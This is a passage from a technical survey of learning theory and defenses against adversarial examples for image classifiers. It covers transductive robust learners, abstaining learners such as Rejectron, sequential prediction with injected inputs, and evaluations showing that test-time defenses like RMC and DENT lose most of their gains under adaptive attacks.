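4. **Mistakes rarely all fall in the test half.** Drawing two samples of n is the same as drawing 2n examples and splitting them at random. Consider one fixed labeling that is wrong on s of the 2n inputs. The first of these lands in the test half with probability 1/2, and each further one with a probability below 1/2, given that the earlier ones did. All s land there with probability at most 2^(−s).
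5. **Combine the two counts.** If h errs on more than a share ε of the batch, then one of the (2n)^d labelings has more than εn mistakes, all in the test half. The probability of this is at most (2n)^d · 2^(−εn).

Setting the last expression equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most

(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the numerator is 142.9 + 6.6 = 149.5, so the learner makes at most 149 mistakes on 10,000 test inputs, about 1.5%. The bound holds for all possible attacks at once because the altered inputs do not appear after step 2.

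If the training inputs are natural, the first condition can be weakened to h(x) = y at each training input. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Montasser and colleagues assume that the test batch is as large as the training set. The same proof works for a batch of m inputs if m/(n + m) replaces 1/2 in step 4. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, it gives the following limits.

| Test inputs in the batch | Mistakes, at most | Share of the batch |
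|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 149 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,266 | 1.3% |

For a batch of 10, the formula allows 14 mistakes, so it guarantees nothing.

### A dimension that takes the attacker into account

Step 3 counts more labelings than necessary, because the learner only uses classifiers that are constant on certain sets of the form U⁻¹(z). Montasser and colleagues define a relaxed robust shattering dimension that counts only the labelings these classifiers produce. It is the largest k for which there are natural inputs x_1, …, x_k such that, for every choice of labels y_1, …, y_k, the attacker could move each x_i to some z_i so that a single member of H outputs y_i on all of U⁻¹(z_i), for every i. The realizable bound still holds if d is replaced by this dimension, which is never larger than d.

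The relaxed dimension can be much smaller than d. If the inputs fall into 10 groups, the attacker can replace an input with any other in its group, and H contains every classifier, then d is infinite. But the relaxed dimension is only 10, because two inputs from the same group can't receive different labels. The error is therefore again at most 1.5% for n = 10,000.

For linear classifiers and attacks within a ball, the relaxed dimension brings almost no improvement over d. In this case U⁻¹ equals U, and the relaxed dimension is at least the robust shattering dimension RS_U. In the construction with touching balls, RS_U was at least p − 1, and d is only p + 1.

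### When no classifier is perfect

Let η₂ be the lowest robust error of any member of H against the stronger attacker. If η₂ is above zero, there may be no classifier that meets both conditions everywhere. The learner then computes, for each member of H, the share of training inputs that fail the first condition and the share of test inputs that fail the second. It picks the member for which the larger of the two shares is smallest.

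The best member fails on about a share η₂ of each sample, so the chosen classifier h fails on no more than about η₂ of either. With η₂ = 4%, and ignoring sampling error, h is wrong on at most 4% of the natural training inputs and so on about 4% of the natural test inputs. It may give the altered version a different label on another 4%. The total is 8%, and the general bound is

2η₂ + a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

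The paper also states a bound of 3η₂ with the relaxed dimension in place of d, but the proof does not establish it. The last step substitutes η₂ for a term that is about 58% when η₂ is 4%. This substitution is valid only if η₂ is above about 87%.

### Twice the attack radius

The stronger attacker is needed because of the second condition, which requires h to be constant on the whole ball of radius r around z. Since z may already be a distance r from the natural input, that ball can contain points up to 2r from the natural input. A classifier that withstands only attacks of radius r may therefore fail the condition.

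This can make the guarantee useless for an easy problem. Suppose r = 1 and inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, 0 to 4 and 6 to 10, with a different label on each. The threshold at 5 has zero robust error. At radius 2, it fails on inputs between 3 and 7, which are a quarter of all inputs, and no other threshold does better. The guarantee is therefore an error of at most 50% plus sampling error, and a constant classifier achieves 50% without any training. If the gap between the intervals ran from 2 to 8 instead, η₂ would be zero and the realizable bound would apply.

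The error of the tolerant learners from an earlier section is also compared with that of classifiers that withstand a larger radius, (1 + γ)r. The transductive learner corresponds to γ = 1, while the tolerant learners allow γ to be arbitrarily small but need more examples.

Montasser and colleagues asked whether a transductive learner could compete with the best robust error at the original radius. They noted that this would need a different method, because their learner fails for some classes with d = 1 and some sources, where the best robust error is 0% at the original radius and 100% at the increased one.

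### Why the learner gives no classifier for future inputs

In ordinary learning, a transductive learner can be turned into a supervised one. The supervised learner splits its training set in half and ignores the labels of one half. When a new input arrives, it mixes the input in with the unlabeled half, runs the transductive learner on this batch and reports the new input's label. All the inputs in the batch come from the same source, so the new one is no more likely to be mislabeled than any other. If the transductive learner errs on 1.5% of a batch, the supervised one errs with probability 1.5%.

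With an attacker, the new input is altered and the rest of the batch is not. The learner can't alter the others to match, because it does not know what the attacker would have done to them. Montasser and colleagues explain that the conversion makes the attacker's task much easier. In the transductive setting, the attacker must cause mistakes on many inputs in one batch, but after the conversion it only needs to cause a mistake on the new input.

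The conversion can fail badly, as in the following example, which is not in the paper. There are a million natural inputs, all with label 0, and the attacker can replace each with one altered version. H contains the constant classifier 0 and, for each natural input, a classifier that outputs 1 on that input and its altered version and 0 everywhere else. Here d = 1, and the constant classifier has zero error even against the stronger attacker.

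The rule allows any choice among the classifiers that meet both conditions. A learner could therefore choose the constant classifier unless exactly one test input in the batch is altered, and in that case choose the classifier that outputs 1 on this input, provided that the training set does not rule it out. This learner does well in the transductive setting, making at most one mistake on a batch, apart from rare repeats of the same natural input. But when it is converted using 5,000 training examples and 4,999 unlabeled ones, the new input is the only altered one in the batch, so the learner labels it 1. This is wrong unless the input also appears in the training half, so the robust error is about 99.5%.

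A more sensible way of choosing would avoid this failure. But the theorem covers every way of choosing, including the one that fails, so it can't by itself guarantee anything about the converted learner.

The conversion does work for transductive learners whose guarantee holds for a single test input, such as the graph learners described earlier, because a supervised learner can run one of them on each new input.

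### After the 2026 bounds

Conversely, any supervised learner can label the batch by training as usual and classifying each altered test input. It mislabels the altered version of a test input x only if its classifier is wrong somewhere in U(x), so its expected error rate on the batch is at most its robust error.

The 2026 results on supervised learners therefore resolve the open question. Binomial bagging, which takes a majority vote over classifiers trained on random subsets, labels a batch with an expected error on the order of d/n whenever some member of H has zero robust error at radius r. In the agnostic setting, as n grows, the bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri approaches η, the best robust error at radius r, while the transductive bound approaches 2η₂. If η is 4% and η₂ is 10%, these limits are 4% and 20%.

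No transductive learner can guarantee error of lower order than d/n for every perturbation map. When the attacker can't change the inputs, the problem is ordinary transductive learning, and Montasser and colleagues point out that the unlabeled test inputs then give no worst-case advantage.

| | Transductive learner | Bagging, applied to each test input |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the best member of H at | radius 2r | radius r |
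| Error, realizable | d·log n/n | d/n |
| Training runs | One for each batch | On the order of d*, once |
| Labels come from | One member of H | A vote |
| Altered training inputs | Allowed | Not covered |

When its assumption holds, the transductive learner still has the smaller proven error bound at realistic sample sizes. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, Hanneke and Shaeiri's counting argument bounds the expected error of the full vote by about 3.5%, and the transductive learner's bound is 1.5%. The bagging bound is smaller only above about 17 billion examples. In practice, bagging may do much better than its bound.

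It also takes less computation to train for a single batch, because it solves one optimization problem, whereas the vote can need d* training runs, by Montasser's lower bound. But it must solve a new problem for every batch, while the vote needs no further training.

Whether the labels come from a single member of H matters less. Montasser and colleagues observe that any transductive learner can be made proper by replacing its labels with the closest labeling of the batch that a member of H can produce. In the realizable setting, this at most doubles the error. The same step would work on labels from a bagged vote.

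Bagging has a harder time matching the transductive learner's tolerance of altered training inputs. If an attacker moves each training input by up to r according to a fixed rule, bagging can train on balls of radius 2r around the altered inputs, which contain every point the attacker could reach from the natural ones. But this works only if some member of H withstands attacks of radius 3r. The transductive learner needs a member of H that withstands attacks of radius only 2r, and it allows the attacker to choose all the alterations together after seeing both samples.

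### A batch that reveals nothing

Attias and colleagues used the touching-balls example to show what natural unlabeled inputs can save. In this example, the source uses only one input, a_i or b_i, from each of 1,000 pairs, and the members of H differ only at the points u_i where the two balls of a pair touch. Neither paper applies the transductive setting to this class, but the result is easy to work out.

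The attacker moves every test input to its touching point. The batch is then a list of points u_i, which looks the same whichever input of each pair the source uses. The learner therefore has to guess on every pair missing from the training set, as a supervised learner does. With 1,000 labels, its expected error is the same 18%, even if the batch contains a million test inputs.

The transductive learner may do worse than guessing. Every member of H gives a_i and b_i different labels, and U⁻¹(u_i) contains both, so every member fails the second condition at every test input. All members then tie at 100%, whatever their training errors, and the learner could return one that mislabels the entire batch. This does not contradict the theorem, because its bound guarantees nothing when η₂ is 100%. Bagging does better. If RERM outputs 0 at every touching point that its training subset leaves open,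 the vote errs only on the missed pairs with label 1. That is 18% on average if the source's choices are random, and no learner can improve on it.

Natural unlabeled inputs solve the problem because they show which input of each pair the source uses. Unaltered test inputs would do the same. Suppose a learner has 1,000 labels and a batch of 10,000 test inputs, and the attacker alters only 9,000 of them. The 1,000 unaltered inputs are then as useful as 1,000 more labels, and the error on the whole batch falls from 18% to about 6%. An attacker who wants to cause the most mistakes will therefore alter every input.

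The argument extends to every class and perturbation map. Montasser and colleagues' proof of their lower bound for supervised learners uses RS_U points z_i, each of which the attacker can reach from two natural inputs with opposite labels. If the attacker presents z_i in both cases, the test batch contains no information about the labels. Transductive learners therefore also need on the order of RS_U/ε labels in the realizable setting, however large the batch. GRASS can learn with about VC_U/ε labels because its unlabeled inputs are natural.

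If the learner had enough natural inputs to know which ones the source can produce, it would also not need the doubled radius. The second condition could then require only that h give z the same label as those members of U⁻¹(z) that the source can produce. Any classifier with zero robust error at radius r meets this condition, because it gives such an input and all its altered versions the same label. The true natural input is still among those checked, so the counting proof still holds. For the touching balls, if the learner found that only a_i could have led to u_i, it would label u_i with 1.

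## Arbitrary test inputs and the option to abstain

So far, the learner has known the perturbation map U and the attacker has stayed within it, but real attackers don't have to. For example, spammers get explicit images past filters by laying a large, plainly visible colored rectangle over them. Test inputs can also change without an attacker, as when a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 is given its first scan of a COVID patient.

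*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore drops U. Training inputs come from a distribution P, and a target classifier in H labels them. The test inputs can be anything, but the same target labels them. In return, the learner sees the whole unlabeled test batch and may abstain on any input.

### Why some abstention is unavoidable

If P always produces the same input, the training labels may reveal nothing about any other input, so a learner that answers everything could be wrong on the whole test batch. The learner also needs to see the test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one input that the learner answers wrongly can fill the batch with copies of it. Seeing the whole batch helps because a dense cluster of test inputs where there are no training inputs is suspicious, even if each copy looks harmless by itself.

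Intervals on a line, which output 1 between two endpoints and 0 outside them, show how abstention can work. If some training inputs have label 1, the target's endpoints must lie in the two gaps between these inputs and their nearest neighbors with label 0. The learner abstains on inputs in both gaps and makes no mistakes elsewhere.

If every training input has label 0, the target's interval could lie in any gap between neighboring training inputs. The learner can choose a limit k, reject the test inputs in every gap that holds more than k of them, and answer 0 on the rest. The target's interval fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes.

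With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, at most 99 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs. If P is smooth, the average gap has probability 0.01% under P, and the 99 largest together have about 5.6%. The learner is therefore wrong on at most 1% of the test batch and rejects at most about 5.6% of future inputs from P, wherever the attacker puts the test inputs. With k = 200, the limits are 2% and about 3.1%.

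### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to every class of finite VC dimension d. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labeled training inputs, n unlabeled test inputs and an error limit ε:

1. Run ERM on the training sample to get a classifier h.
2. Search H for the classifier c with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that are not yet rejected and on which c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
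3. If the best score is at most ε, stop, and answer with h on every input that is not rejected.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

The weight Λ is n + 1, so one disagreement on the training sample outweighs anything c could gain on the whole test batch. The chosen c therefore fits the training data as well as h does but contradicts h on many test inputs, and the labels do not determine which is right. If all labels in the interval example are 0 and h is the constant 0, the best c covers the gap with the most test inputs.

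ERM can also carry out the search in step 2, using an artificial sample with Λ copies of each training input, labeled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, given the opposite of h's label. The member of H with the fewest errors on this sample has the highest score. Each round calls ERM once and rejects more than a share ε of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

### Few mistakes and few needless rejections

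The main guarantee holds against a very strong attacker. After the learner fits h, the source draws n natural test inputs from P. The attacker knows these inputs, the training set, the target and the learner's code, and may replace any number of the test inputs with anything. The learner decides what to reject only after these replacements.

The error limit always holds. The target agrees with h on every training input, so it is a candidate for c in every round. If h still answered more than a share ε of the batch incorrectly, the target would score above ε and the algorithm would not stop.

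The learner could meet this limit by rejecting everything, so a second guarantee limits the rejections. It counts the natural test inputs, as they were before the attack, that fall in the rejected region. Rejectron never rejects a training input, and natural test inputs come from the same distribution. Fewer than 1/ε classifiers, together with h, define the rejected region, so by Sauer's lemma it can split the 2n natural inputs in at most about (2n)^(2d/ε) ways. The counting argument from the previous section then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of natural test inputs in the region is at most

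(2d·log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ))/n.

A smaller ε gives fewer mistakes but allows more rejections. Both shares are at most

√(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

when ε equals this expression. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, that is 17%, compared with 1.5% for the transductive learner that knows U. Reducing both shares to 1% takes about 4.6 million training inputs and as many test inputs.

A similar bound with larger constants holds for PQ learning, where the test inputs come from a distribution Q and the guarantee also applies to future inputs from Q.

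No such guarantee is possible for rejections on Q, since Q may have nothing in common with P. But the share of Q that the learner rejects is at most the share of P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the smallest share of inputs that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

This bound can be loose. Suppose a classifier of edible mushrooms trains on 100 equally common species, and the test inputs come from nine of these and one new species, all equally common. The distance between the two distributions is 91%, but a learner that accepts every familiar species rejects at most 10% of the test inputs.

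Abstaining can also lead to some groups of people being rejected more often than others. Commercial classifiers that guess gender from a photograph are much less accurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained few such faces. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases, because it would reject these faces more often. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, or not using machine learning at all.

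### Why the rate is a square root

Rejectron's bounds fall as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which is slower than the d/n rate at which error falls in ordinary realizable learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) for every class.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, their construction makes P uniform over the numbers from 1 to 80,000 and Q uniform over the first 894. The target outputs 1 at ten of these 894 numbers and 0 everywhere else. The training sample misses about 88% of the 894 numbers, including about nine of the ten with label 1. If the learner answers 0 on the missing numbers, it errs on about 1% of Q. If it rejects them, it rejects about 1% of P. If it mixes the two, its error rate on Q and its rejection rate on P still add up to about 1%, whereas d/n is 0.1%.

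More test inputs do not help here, because even a learner that knew Q exactly would not know which inputs are labeled 1. A second construction shows that the test batch must also be large. With m test inputs, errors and rejections together are at least on the order of √(d/min(m, n)).

### Noisy labels

The agnostic version assumes that some classifier in H has error at most η on both the training and the test distribution, and that the learner knows η. Even a small η can lead to a much higher error or rejection rate. Suppose each of ten points has probability 1% under P, all training labels are 0, and the target outputs 1 at one of the ten points, so its training error is 1%. The test inputs are spread evenly over the ten points, and the target labels them correctly. The learner cannot tell from the training data which point the target labels 1. If it answers 0 on all ten points, it errs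 on 10% of the test inputs, and if it rejects them, it rejects 10% of P.

In general, the error and rejection rates must sum to at least √(η/8) for some sources. Rejectron with a smaller Λ of about 1/√(8η) guarantees an error rate of at most 2√(2η) + 2η and a rejection rate of at most 4√(2η), plus terms that shrink as n grows. For η = 1% these bounds are 30% and 57%, and for η = 4% the bound on rejections exceeds 100%. A supervised robust learner that knows U approaches an error rate of η.

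Label noise does less damage if it flips each label at random with a probability below ½. A learner can then use a training sample whose size grows as n² to correct the labels of n inputs, and run Rejectron on those inputs as if there had been no noise.

### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lowercase letters and used two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set consisted of new images of the same kind. The other half of the first set consisted of uppercase versions of the letters. For the other half of the second set, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 out of 256.

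The experiments used a variant called URejectron, not Rejectron itself. URejectron ignores the training labels and looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. In the simplest form, which was the one tested, a second classifier learns to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and the learner rejects whatever looks most like a test input. With either a random forest (3.6% error on ordinary letters) or a small neural network (1.3%), a suitable cutoff gave few rejections of ordinary letters and few errors on each test set.

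For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone.

| Inputs | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lowercase letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half uppercase | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Half near-copies of mistakes | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handled the uppercase letters well but failed on the repeated mistakes, as any method that ignores the test batch must. The 76.8% figure can't be a share of all the inputs it answered, because it made almost no errors on ordinary letters, and the near-copies, which make up half of the set, are at most 66% of the inputs it answered.

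These are small tests, and the near-copies are easy to detect as a group. An attacker who spread out the altered inputs would be harder to notice, but would need the model to make many different mistakes.

### Learners that need less than ERM

Rejectron calls ERM on artificial samples that usually no member of H fits, and minimizing errors on such samples is computationally intractable even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced ERM with an easier subroutine, a reliable learner. Such a learner finds a classifier that almost never outputs 1 on an example labeled 0 and, subject to that, catches as many of the examples labeled 1 as possible. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, has four steps:

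1. Train an ordinary classifier c on the labeled data.
2. Take the inputs where c outputs 0. Mix training inputs, with their true labels, and test inputs, all labeled 1, in equal parts.
3. Run the reliable learner on this mixture and reject the inputs where its classifier outputs 1. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until a round rejects very few of them.
4. Do the same where c outputs 1, with the labels exchanged.

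The target never outputs 1 on a training input labeled 0. As long as c wrongly outputs 0 on a noticeable share of the remaining test inputs, the target outputs 1 on those inputs, so the reliable learner must find a classifier that outputs 1 on about as many.

The split by c's output is necessary. Suppose H contains the lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. Every line through the origin separates a point from its opposite, so none has u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

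Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning therefore appears to lie between ordinary and agnostic learning in difficulty:

- A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. No one knows an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels, but a PQ learner can reject every test input that is not a combination of training inputs and work out the labels of the rest.
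- A conjunction outputs 1 if certain bits are all 1. Conjunctions are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve a problem that has been open since 1984, learning formulas that join several conjunctions with "or".

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (TDS), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for efficient algorithms by settling for a weaker guarantee. A TDS learner either rejects the entire test set or returns a classifier with error at most ε on it. It must accept, with high probability, when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

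One of their methods assumes Gaussian training inputs. The learner computes the average of each product of up to k coordinates over the test inputs, and rejects the test set if any average differs too much from its Gaussian value. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. If the averages match, two polynomials of degree k that are close on the training distribution are also close on the test distribution.

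For linear classifiers through the origin, a related algorithm runs in time polynomial in the input dimension p and 1/ε. It also tolerates noise better than any PQ learner can, because its error is proportional to the sum of the best classifier's training and test errors rather than to a square root. The ten-point example does not rule this out, because the ten points make up 10% of the training inputs but all of the test inputs, and a TDS learner may reject such a test set.

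Some classes remain hard for TDS learners. With Gaussian training inputs, every TDS learner for convex sets takes time exponential in p, while ordinary learners take time exponential in about √p.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution into an efficient PQ learner. Without assumptions on the training distribution, the weaker demand of TDS learning therefore does not make efficient learning any easier.

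When the TDS learner rejects a set of m test inputs, it has distinguished them from m training inputs. If we replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, at least one replacement must change the probability of rejection by about 1/m, which gives a weak test of whether a single input came from the training or the test distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the input space into three kinds of region. Where the TDS learner accepts, they use its classifier. Where nearly all the probability comes from the test distribution, they abstain. Where nearly all of it comes from the training distribution, they can assign any label, since few test inputs fall there.

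The hardness results for PQ learning therefore also apply to TDS learning, including for linear classifiers whose inputs all lie some distance from the boundary. For linear classifiers, this hardness disappears if, before seeing the test set, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

### Inputs injected into a stream

Many systems must answer each input as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of T inputs in which some come from P and an attacker injects the others. The learner predicts or abstains on each input, then sees its true label. Mistakes count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on inputs from P. The labels take the place of seeing the batch in advance, because whenever an attacker causes a mistake, the learner then sees the right answer.

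If the learner knows P, it can make very few errors. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give a learner that tracks the set V of classifiers in H that fit all labels so far. It scores V by the sum of β^k·ρ_k over k from 0 to d, where ρ_k is the probability that V shatters k random inputs from P and β is a number the learner chooses. For each new input, it computes the score V would have after each of the two possible labels. It abstains if both scores are large, and otherwise predicts the label with the larger score.

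Each mistake then reduces the score by at least a quarter. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. An input from P leaves both scores large with probability at most 2/β. For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two inputs from P.

If P is unknown, the learner needs a different score, which counts shattered sets among the inputs seen so far. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension, against an attacker who fixes the injected inputs in advance. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that the total error must grow at least as √T for some classes with d = 1. Blanchard and colleagues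 closed the gap between these upper and lower bounds. The table omits constants and, in the third row, logarithmic factors.

| | Learner knows P | Mistakes | Abstentions on inputs from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | d²·log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Yes | d·log T | 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | No | T^(3/4) | d²·T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | No | √(dT) | √(dT) |

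Dividing the last row by T gives √(d/T), the same rate as Rejectron's. When the attacker reacts to the learner's answers and P is unknown, bounds are known only for certain classes. For linear classifiers, these bounds include an extra factor of about p⁵.

### Compared with a known perturbation map

Letting a learner abstain removes the need to specify what the attacker can do, but the attacker can then make it abstain. If the attacker alters a tenth of the batch, Rejectron rejects at most that tenth plus the share of unaltered inputs it is allowed to reject. If the attacker alters every input, Rejectron may reject them all.

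This happens in the touching-balls example when the attacker moves every test input to its touching point. For any h, some c agrees with h on the whole training sample and disagrees with it at every touching point, so Rejectron rejects the entire batch in the first round. The learner answers none of the test inputs, yet both guarantees hold because it makes no mistakes and rejects no natural input.

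A learner that knows U can do better by combining the two approaches. The target is constant on U(x), so each training input has the same label as its touching point. Rejectron's guarantees still hold if the learner adds these correctly labeled points to the training sample and raises Λ to match. With 1,000 labels, the learner has seen about 63% of the pairs. It answers correctly on those and rejects the other 37% of the batch, where a supervised robust learner has to guess.

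## Defenses that adapt to the test batch

Montasser and colleagues suggested a way to adapt their transductive learner to neural networks. When a batch of test images arrives, an engineer would run adversarial training on the labeled images and the unlabeled test images together. The network must classify the labeled images correctly under attack, but its prediction for each test image only has to stay the same.

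Other researchers had already built defenses that update a network at test time. Their published results looked far better than those of adversarial training alone, but most of the gain disappeared when attackers took the updates into account.

### Two early defenses

Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, proposed a defense (RMC for short) that handles one image at a time:

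1. Before deployment, attack the training images and store the altered copies with their true labels. For CIFAR-10, the store held 50,000 natural images and 200,000 altered ones.
2. When a test image arrives, find the 1,024 stored images whose internal features in the network are closest to its own.
3. Train the network further on these neighbors, then classify the test image.
4. Train briefly on ordinary training images to undo any bias from the neighbors, and keep the weights for the next test image.

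The altered copies in the store matter because an attacked picture of a car resembles a truck to the network. The picture's nearest unaltered neighbors are mostly trucks, and training on them alone would reinforce the mistake. Altered copies of many classes also lie nearby, so the neighbors have varied labels. Wu and colleagues argue that training on this mix makes the network unlearn the patterns that attacks exploit. The method uses the test image only to select training examples and never requires the network to classify slightly changed versions of it the same way.

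Under a standard gradient attack, RMC raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 6.7% to 87.5%. But the attacker had computed the alterations against the original network. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker use the network as it stood after adapting to the previous image, accuracy fell to 14.9%. They considered this attack impractical because other users' images would usually arrive first and change the network again.

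DENT (defensive entropy minimization), a method from 2021, works on batches of 128 images and can start from any adversarially trained network. For each batch, it takes six small steps that adjust only the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers, making each prediction more confident while keeping the predictions spread over the classes. It then restores the original parameters before the next batch. Its designers reported gains of more than 20 points under AutoAttack.

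### Attackers who run the defense themselves

These defenses are hard to evaluate because the network that labels a batch depends on the batch. An attacker can find images that fool the current network, but the defense changes the network when it receives them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes an attack that repeatedly runs a private copy of the defense and looks for altered images that fool many of the resulting networks at once. Such images usually fool the defender's network too. The attacker knows the training data, the starting network and the algorithm, but not the random choices the defender makes afterwards.

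The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8. DANN trains a new network for each batch, with features that do not reveal whether an image came from the training set or the test batch.

| Defense | Starting network alone | Defended, under AutoAttack | Defended, under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
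| DENT, network of Carmon and colleagues | 57.3% | 80.1% | 58.4% |
| DANN, ordinary network | 0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |

RMC made the adversarially trained network less robust. Chen and colleagues tested DENT on seven robust networks. It appeared to gain 21 to 27 points under AutoAttack, but under the strongest attack its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4.

DENT did worse still when the attacker could collect up to 256 images and choose their order. Chen and colleagues sorted the images by label, so that each batch contained only some of the ten classes, while DENT encourages predictions spread over all ten. All seven networks were then 2.5 to 7.7 points less accurate with DENT than without it.

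They also tried URejectron, the abstaining learner from the experiments with handwritten letters, on photographs of traffic signs. It rejected the altered images from one standard attack but accepted those from another. It also rejected natural images that were slightly brighter than usual, although the classifier labeled 98.9% of them correctly.

### Nine more defenses

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine other methods on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew every detail except the random choices. Some methods update the network, and others change each image before classification. All nine had lower accuracy under attack than published, and four had less than half the published figure. The methods took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image as the network alone.

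Five of the nine start from a network that is already robust, so they show whether the adaptation adds anything.

| What the defense does at test time | Network alone | Published | Remeasured | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the features through a layer that settles into a stable state | 53.9% | 57.8% | 52.2% | 2× |
| Changes the image to raise the network's loss summed over all classes | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 46× |
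| Changes the image to raise confidence in the network's first answer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Changes the image until a detector no longer recognizes an attack | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Changes the image to make the features of its random variations agree | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 407× |

None of the five defenses improved on its starting network. The third could not have, because it raises the network's confidence in its first answer without changing that answer. This only makes the confidence useless to attacks that rely on it, and the apparent gain disappeared under an attack that uses only the predicted label.

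Some researchers were also misled because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network. Several teams had run it on the starting network and then tested the defended network on the resulting images. Since the starting network was already robust, most of their "attacked" images were clean.

The last defense in the table compares each image with others in the same batch. Under a weak attack, it improved on the starting network when the attacker had also altered those other images. The improvement disappeared when Croce and colleagues replaced the other images with separate ones that the attacker could not see.

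### Training on the test batch

None of these methods follows the procedure of Montasser and colleagues. The closest is *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which trains a new network after receiving the altered test images. The loss combines ordinary adversarial training on the labeled images, which has 85% of the weight, with a penalty if an attack on a test image changes the network's answer.

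The full method also abstains on an image if altering it further, by up to a quarter of the attack radius, would change the answer. Abstaining counts as correct on an altered image and as an error on an unaltered one. The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 with each part switched on or off.

| Trained on | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 51.6% | 72.5% |
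| Labeled images and test batch | 51.6% | 73.9% |

Without abstention, training on the test batch did not improve accuracy, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reduced accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0%. Palumbo and colleagues compare their result of 73.9% with 66.6% for the best network then on RobustBench, but that network had to classify every image, while theirs was also scored as correct when it abstained on altered images.

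### The advantage of training last

The 51.6% in the first row is still well above the 44.8% that Palumbo and colleagues measured for a network trained in advance. Chen and colleagues had found a similar gain by waiting for the test batch, then running adversarial training from scratch on the labeled images with new random choices. Accuracy under attack rose from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST.

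This gain comes from making the attacker fix the altered images before the network exists, not from any information in the batch. In these tests, the attacker tuned the images against ten networks trained in the same way with different random choices, and the defender then used another one. Training more networks might make the attack stronger.

Bagging relies on a similar effect, since its models fail on different inputs. Here the networks' weaknesses overlap considerably, since images tuned against ten networks still fooled a new one 46% of the time. A vote among adversarially trained networks might therefore help somewhat, but many images would still fool most of them.

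### Streams that contain attacked images

Engineers also update networks at test time to handle changes in the data that have nothing to do with attacks, such as when a network trained on photographs has to classify sketches. A popular method called Tent adjusts the normalization layers to make predictions more confident, much as DENT does, but it carries the changes over from batch to batch. An attacker who adds altered images to the test data can therefore also affect how the network labels other people's images.

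Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the damage on PACS, an image dataset with four styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Their attacker could not see the deployed network and used a substitute to prepare the altered images. The table gives averages over the four styles.

| | No images attacked | All images attacked |
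|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no adaptation | 80.1% | 37.6% |
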